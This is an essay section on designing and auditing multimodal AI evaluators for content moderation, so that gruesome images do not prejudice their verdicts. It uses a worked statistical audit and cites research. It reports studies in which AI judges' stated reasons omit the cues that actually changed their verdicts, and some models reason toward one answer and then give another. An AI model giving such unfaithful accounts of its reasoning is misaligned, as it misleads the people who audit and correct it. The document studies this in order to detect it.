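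A strict ban on images of graphic violence is reasonable on a dating app, because people rarely use dating apps to document atrocities. On Facebook or Instagram, the same ban would remove honest records of atrocities, most reliably those showing the worst violence. Moderation on those platforms should consider context even if doing so causes more errors, particularly if a warning screen can make those errors less harmful.

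Warning screens matter because they raise the threshold for removing a post, which can be calculated with the same formula as a juror's threshold. If wrongly removing a witness's video is as harmful as wrongly leaving up a celebration of violence, a platform should remove a post when it is more than 50% likely to be a celebration. If a warning screen halves the harm of leaving a celebration up, the threshold rises to 1 divided by 1.5, or 67%. The benefit depends on how well screens protect viewers, and some human rights organisations told the Board that screens may limit how many people see their posts.

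The Oversight Board thinks AI may eventually be better at recognising, at scale, when someone shares graphic content to raise awareness, which would weaken the case for removing such videos by default. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board also warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, which are common ways to celebrate violence. Until models judge purpose more reliably, a platform could let them apply warning screens on their own, but have a person check a graphic post before deleting it for what its author seems to mean.

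## How to design and test a multimodal evaluator

The surest way to keep a picture from prejudicing an evaluator is to leave it out of the input, but many decisions need the picture. In those cases, the evaluator should use the picture only for the questions it is relevant to and record what the picture changed. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but nobody appears to have tested all of it.

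### A decision procedure

Take the post in which someone blamed soldiers for a neighbour's injury and shared a photograph of his forearm, cut to the muscle. An evaluator could judge it in seven steps:

1. List the questions to decide. Is muscle visible? Does the author take pleasure in the injury? Does the author threaten anyone? *(Tested.)*
2. Have a separate component, the gatekeeper, say which questions the photograph bears on. A close-up of an arm bears on whether muscle is visible, but not on whether the author is making a threat. *(Tested only in a weaker form.)*
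3. Extract the facts those questions need in neutral words, such as "a cut across the inner forearm, with muscle visible". *(Partly tested.)*
4. Record a verdict on every question without the photograph. *(Partly tested.)*
5. Give a second verdict with the photograph on the questions the gatekeeper selected. *(Partly tested.)*
6. If a verdict changes, require the evaluator to cite a visual fact that is relevant to that question. *(A proposal.)*
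7. Send any change without such a fact to a person. *(A proposal.)*

When the evaluator sees only the caption, it should answer "cannot tell" on whether muscle is visible. Once it sees the photograph, it can change its answer to yes and cite the muscle. The gatekeeper might be unsure whether the photograph is relevant to the author's pleasure, since a photograph can show someone grinning beside a victim. If the gatekeeper lets the evaluator see the photograph, and the evaluator changes its verdict on pleasure to yes but cites only the amount of blood, a person should review the post.

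The order resembles sequential unmasking in forensic laboratories. A model has an advantage over a fingerprint examiner because it can reach each verdict in a fresh run, without access to the other verdict.

### Choosing the questions and screening the picture

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, built a moderation system that splits each rule into conditions and asks a vision-language model about them separately. For a rule against showing fatal injuries, the system asks whether a person or animal is visible, whether the body has bloody injuries, and whether the injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. The image breaks the rule only if every answer is yes. With the largest model, accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 85.5% when the same model received all the rules at once. The test used about 1,400 images, all AI-generated, so real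 photographs might be harder to judge.

The system also rewrites vague rules as objective ones. One rule forbade showing people in swimwear with their legs apart "in a suggestive way", and the new version forbids an angle of more than 90 degrees between the legs. Accuracy on the rule rose from 74% to 98%. But a diver in mid-air could break the new rule without being suggestive. People who write an evaluator's questions should check that an easier question still covers what the policy is about.

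Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, as a gatekeeper. It removed 67% of the rules from consideration and kept 96.6% of those that the images broke. This saved time, but CLIP only measures whether a picture and a rule are about similar things. A photograph of a wound closely matches a rule against enjoying violence, even when it doesn't indicate whether the author enjoys violence. The gatekeeper in the procedure must judge what the photograph is evidence of, which is harder.

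The gatekeeper may also share the evaluator's prejudices. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined a huge collection of captioned web images that developers use to train models. The collection disproportionately linked men and people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern with crime-related and negative content. The rates at which words and genders occurred together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in an image generator. A gatekeeper and an evaluator that learned from similar data could both treat a Black man's face as relevant to whether a post is threatening.

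One remedy is for people to list in advance the kinds of visual fact that can count for each question. If the question is whether the author took pleasure in an injury, the list might include a grin, a thumbs-up or a laughing emoji pasted over the wound, but not the amount of blood or anyone's race. The gatekeeper would only need to look for listed items, and the system could withhold the picture from any question for which it found none, by leaving the picture out or masking its tokens. The list would sometimes miss something relevant, so the gatekeeper should be able to refer unusual pictures to a person.

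### Putting the picture into words

Written facts can limit a picture's influence. In the moral dilemmas, most of the models Yang and colleagues tested responded to their own captions much as they did to typed text. The judge in Tu and colleagues' system also works from written findings.

But a description can leave out the detail that matters. *Read Before You Use* (2026) tested a system that stores pictures to answer later questions about them. When model-written captions replaced the pictures, only 61% to 67% of the cases still contained enough information for an answer, and accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points. The model wrote the captions without access to the questions. An evaluator should therefore list its questions before it describes anything, because a model told to look for muscle is less likely to write only "an injured arm".

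Descriptions seem to work better for simple recognition. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a system that classified images from text descriptions alone was competitive on six benchmarks, although some systems that used the images directly were more accurate. People could also read the descriptions to see what the system had relied on.

An evaluator given both the picture and a general description may judge details less accurately than one given only the picture. In *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), adding a model's own caption to the picture improved its answers about the whole scene but worsened its answers about details, because its attention moved from the picture to the caption. A short list of facts chosen for each question might avoid this problem.

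The wording of the extracted facts can also introduce prejudice. The instructions could ask for locations and sizes and forbid words such as "savage", but even harmless words can bias a judgment. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that gave "smiling" as a reason both to label a man an engineer and to label a woman a homemaker. The extracted facts should therefore omit a person's sex and race unless a question depends on them.

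A gruesome picture can also lead a model to report details that the picture doesn't show. When Wang and colleagues showed a VLM an image of an animal with blood on the ground near its feet and asked whether the animal's throat was slit, the model wrongly answered yes.

### Comparing verdicts with and without the picture

For each condition, Wang and colleagues' system compares how strongly the model favours "yes" with and without the image. Some models tended not to say that any injury looked fatal, so a score below 50% did not rule out a fatal-looking injury in the image. The change in score when the image was added was more informative.

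Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 10% without the image. The system accepts the condition immediately if the image raises the score above 82%, rejects it if the score falls below 7%, and runs further checks if the score is in between. Comparing the scores with and without the image, together with a check on the image's background, raised one model's accuracy from 66.6% to 87.4%.

This correction accounts for a model's expectations about the question, but it may not catch prejudice, because a bloody image can raise the score without justifying the increase. The background check is more useful for that, as the system cuts the main subject out of the image and asks the question again. If the model still answers that the animal's throat is slit, the blood on the ground is probably responsible. The check can't help when the gore is on the victim's body, because cutting out the body removes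 the gore too.

The evaluator could judge the text alone, then the text with the facts extracted from the picture, and then the text with the picture itself. If the facts leave the verdict unchanged but the picture reverses it, either the facts omitted something important or the picture had an effect that its relevant content doesn't explain. A person could then check whether a fact is missing. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't rely on the model's stated reason.

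Telling a model to ignore pictures or converting them to greyscale is easier, but neither is a good substitute. In Omar and colleagues' stress test, pictures changed labels despite such an instruction. Greyscale was meant to spare human moderators distress. A model may respond to blood without anything like distress, so researchers should test greyscale on models before relying on it.

### Why a stated reason is not enough

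Requiring the evaluator to cite a visual fact is useful only if that fact helped cause the change in its verdict. AI judges' explanations often omit what influenced their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), the judges favored answers labeled 2025 over answers labeled 1950, but their justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also found that models' explanations rarely mentioned such cues, even when their verdicts changed sharply.

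Those cues were in text, and models seem even less likely to mention visual ones. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested VLMs by asking which of two objects was closer to the camera. Misleading cues were added to the text, such as a hint, or to the picture, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned the cues more often than other models, but still mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones. Some models reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly gave the other one. A monitoring system could send such cases to a person for review.

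*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' explanations are reliable by removing one object from a picture and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. If explanations were reliable, models would mention an object more often when removing it had a larger effect on the answer. The average correlation between effect and mention was only 0.26 to 0.30 on the two sets of questions when the models answered before explaining, and 0.13 to 0.20 when they wrote their reasoning first.

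The evaluator can test whether its judgment depends on a visual detail it cites by changing that detail. If it says that a post celebrates violence because the author is grinning, an image editor can give him a neutral expression, and the evaluator can judge the post again. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs this way with 300 pictures and questions. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings and still cited the strings after an image editor replaced them with a solid surface. The best model's answers and explanations were consistent with the edited picture about 60% of the time.

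The verdict can reasonably stay the same after such an edit if other evidence still supports it, but the evaluator should stop citing the grin. Passing this test doesn't prove that the stated reason was the real one, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, but it is better evidence than a plausible explanation alone.

Another model might judge those explanations poorly. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* found that 14 models rejected wrong answers about pictures about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with an ordinary justification. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the models also accepted more correct answers. On another set of pictures, drawing a red box around the object named in the wrong answer made models accept the answer even more often. Telling models to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate by 22.7 points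 but slightly lowered another's.

The component that checks a change should therefore receive only the question and the cited fact, without the evaluator's argument. It should first check whether the fact is on the list for that question, then whether the picture shows it.

### What a person should see

A person who reviews an unexplained change in the evaluator's verdict can be swayed by the same photograph. She should read the caption and record her own verdict before she sees the photograph or the evaluator's second verdict. She could then look at a blurred version and unblur only the parts she needs. If there are two reviewers, one could decide the questions the photograph doesn't bear on without ever seeing it.

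If people review only the verdict changes that an evaluator can't explain, they will miss prejudice in an evaluator that always cites a plausible reason. They will also miss an evaluator that ignores every picture, because its verdicts never change. Reviewers should also check a random sample of explained changes and of verdicts that stayed the same.

### Four versions of each case

To test the evaluator, researchers need to know how it should respond to each picture. They can do this with four versions of the same case. Consider the caption announcing the inquest into Tuesday's stabbing, and the question of whether the author takes pleasure in the stabbing:

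| Version | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The caption alone | No |
| Neutral control image | The pavement where it happened, now clean | No |
| Inflammatory image that adds no relevant fact | The same pavement covered in blood | No |
| Image that changes the facts | The author grinning and giving a thumbs-up beside the blood | Yes |

People who don't know the purpose of the test should check that the inflammatory image adds nothing relevant. Researchers also need images that add facts making a post less objectionable. For example, the caption "Best thing I've seen all week" sounds cruel beneath a headline about the stabbing, but not if the picture shows the victim leaving hospital. Without such cases, an evaluator could score well by finding a violation in every alarming picture.

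The pictures of clean and bloody pavements should differ as little as possible, so an image editor is a convenient way to make them. But editing alone can change a model's answers. In a control experiment, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* ran 500 pictures through an editor instructed to preserve their content. This changed 3.6% of one model's answers when it answered before explaining, and 8.0% when it reasoned first. Removing an object changed 9.4% and 13.8%, respectively. Researchers should put both pavement pictures through the editor, so that editing marks can't explain a difference in the model's answers.

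Testers should also run the text-only version twice to measure how often the verdict changes even when the input is the same. They should report how many verdicts change in each direction, as well as the overall flip rate.

A good test also includes a question unrelated to the picture, such as whether the caption is spam. If blood in the picture makes the evaluator more likely to label the caption as spam, as well as more likely to label it as taking pleasure in violence, the evaluator may have become more likely to condemn posts in general. Asking mock jurors about evidence unrelated to the injury serves the same purpose.

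Finally, the tests should vary the race and sex of the person shown. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that several older VLMs tended to attribute negative traits to men and to people with darker skin. In violent pictures, researchers should vary the victim and the apparent attacker separately, since prejudice could affect judgments of each differently. They should also check that a wound is equally visible on each person.

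### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor tests an evaluator on 1,000 invented posts. Each post has the first three versions described above, and the evaluator says whether it breaks a rule against celebrating violence. These are the changes from its original text-only verdicts:

| Input | Verdicts changed (95% confidence interval) | Toward a violation | Away from a violation | Net shift, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
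|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone, repeated | 4% (3.0% to 5.4%) | 20 | 20 | 0 (−1.2 to 1.2) |
| Neutral image | 9% (7.4% to 10.9%) | 45 | 45 | 0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |
| Inflammatory image | 12% (10.1% to 14.2%) | 95 | 25 | 7 (4.9 to 9.1) |

In the repeat run, about 4% of verdicts change even though the input is the same. This noise should be equally likely to change a verdict in either direction, because the two runs are identical and their order doesn't matter.

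Adding a neutral image changes the verdict on about five percentage points more posts than rerunning the evaluator does. The interval for that difference would run only from about 3 to 7 points even if the two sets of changes had no posts in common, so the image almost certainly makes the evaluator less stable. The changes split evenly between harsher and more lenient verdicts, so there is no sign that the image makes the evaluator harsher overall, but a bias of one point in either direction would be easy to miss with 1,000 posts. Even without an overall bias, the 45 people whose posts became violations have good reason to complain.

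The flip rate is only three points higher with the inflammatory image than with the neutral one, and the interval could be as wide as 0.2 to 5.8 points. The direction of the changes is much more worrying. They split 95 to 25, and if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in a billion audits.

The net shift is 95 minus 25, or 70 posts, which is seven points. All of it is excess shift because the inflammatory image adds no relevant fact. Compared with the neutral image, the inflammatory image causes 50 more changes toward a violation and 20 fewer away from one, so the difference in net shift between the two images is also seven points. The interval for that difference depends on how many posts get different verdicts with the two images, but would be no wider than 4.2 to 9.8 points.

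If the evaluator originally found violations in 300 posts, it finds them in 370 with the inflammatory image. The 95 posts that became violations are 13.6% of the 700 it had rated acceptable. An innocent author who posts a bloody picture faces a bigger risk than the seven-point increase suggests, although some of the 95 changes are probably noise. Running every version several times would give a clearer estimate for each post.

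These intervals assume that the posts are independent. If the auditor used the same ten bloody pictures 100 times each, one unusual picture could produce much of the shift. It would be better to use hundreds of pictures and to treat posts that share a picture as one unit when calculating the intervals.

The auditor should also choose the main comparison in advance. With 20 separate comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be about 64%. *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), which compares how AI advisors misreport evidence they receive as text or as an image, is a good example to follow. It counts changes in each direction separately, tests whether one direction is more common, and corrects for multiple comparisons.

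Differences between groups are harder to measure. Suppose the pictures show men in 500 of the posts and women in the other 500, and the net shift is nine points for men and five for women. The interval for that four-point difference is about −0.2 to 8.2, so it might be due to chance. The auditor could instead make two versions of all 1,000 posts, one with a man and one with a woman. If the evaluator flagged 70 posts as violations only with the man and 30 only with the woman, the difference would still be four points, but the interval would narrow to 2.1 to 5.9 because comparing each post with itself removes the differences between posts. The auditor would still need to repeat the comparison with neutral pictures to tell whether blood had widened the gap or the evaluator was always harsher towards men.

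### An evaluator that ignores every picture

Now suppose that the auditor adds the fourth version, in which the picture reverses the correct answer. The evaluator changes its verdict in 81% of these posts. The auditor gives the same tests to a second evaluator that is just as noisy but makes no use of pictures:

| | Evaluator in the audit | Evaluator that ignores pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Changed with a neutral image | 9% | 4% |
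| Changed with an inflammatory image | 12% | 4% |
| Net shift with an inflammatory image | 7 points | 0 points |
| Changed when the picture reversed the correct answer | 81% | 4% |

An evaluator that ignores pictures scores better on every measure except the last, which it fails. This is a realistic risk, because some of the models Zou and colleagues tested were nearly as accurate without the picture as with it.

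An average score would hide an evaluator's failure to use pictures. If the auditor weighted the repeat run and each type of picture equally, a perfectly consistent evaluator that ignored pictures would score 75%. A measure in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* had a similar problem because it counted every unchanged answer as a success. All the models scored between 86% and 96% on it, mostly because few answers changed.

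The 81% average could hide a bias against authors. Suppose half the pictures should have turned an acceptable post into a violation, and the evaluator changed 92% of those verdicts. If the other half should have cleared the author, and it changed only 70% of those, it would be more likely to act on a picture that counts against someone than on one that counts in their favour.

### Who should set the tolerated shift

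How much prejudice is acceptable depends on how bad the mistakes are and who suffers from them, so no statistical test can determine it. A two-point shift toward putting a warning screen on a post might be tolerable, but the same shift toward refusing bail would not be. For an irrelevant face in a bail file, the tolerated shift should be zero, because leaving out the photograph eliminates the shift without removing relevant evidence.

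The company that sells or runs the evaluator shouldn't set the limit alone, since it benefits from a lenient one. For courts, the limit should come from a legislature or a public rule-making body that has heard from prosecutors and defence lawyers. A platform could propose its own limit, but an independent body such as the Oversight Board should be able to see the test results and reject it. In either case, whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing the results.

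They should also require the whole confidence interval to fall within the limit. Otherwise, a company could pass by running a test too small to detect a problem. With a limit of two points in either direction, the evaluator in the audit would narrowly pass with neutral images and clearly fail with inflammatory ones. To show that neutral images shift its verdicts by less than one point, the auditor would need about 3,500 posts, even if equal numbers of verdicts changed in each direction.

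The flip rate, the net shift and the differences between groups should each have a limit, and the evaluator should have to meet a minimum rate of responding to pictures that change the facts. A single combined score would let a company offset racial prejudice with good performance elsewhere.

Comparing an evaluator with human reviewers is useful because an evaluator whose decisions shift by seven points might still be an improvement if the reviewers' decisions shift by 15 in the same test. But matching human reviewers is a poor standard, because it would allow the evaluator to be as prejudiced as they are. For a fair comparison, researchers should show each reviewer only one version of a post, since people can't forget a picture they have already seen.

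### What to log for appeals

Someone who appeals should be able to find out whether the picture changed the decision, and why. The log should contain:

- the text and picture that the evaluator received, with the version of the policy it applied
- the model's version, instructions and settings
- the gatekeeper's answers and the extracted facts
- the verdicts with and without the picture, and any visual fact that the evaluator cited for a change
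- what a human reviewer saw, in what order, and what she decided at each stage.

An appeals court has to guess whether a jury would have convicted without a gruesome photograph. With this log, a person hearing an appeal could see that the evaluator accepted the neighbour's post from the caption alone and called it a celebration of violence only after it received the image of the wound. They could then check whether the cited fact supports that conclusion. The text-only verdict doesn't prove what the right decision was, because it may be wrong or may be one of the 4% that change on a repeat run.

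Appeals should rely on the log rather than a new run of the evaluator, because the company may have replaced the model since the original verdict. The log should also include verdicts that the pictures didn't change. Otherwise, nobody could calculate how often pictures changed a verdict or discover that pictures had stopped affecting the verdicts.

Keeping the pictures intrudes on the privacy of the people in them, who may never have agreed to it. The company should let only people who handle appeals and audits see the pictures, and should delete the pictures once the appeal period ends. It could keep the extracted facts and verdicts longer if they don't identify anyone.
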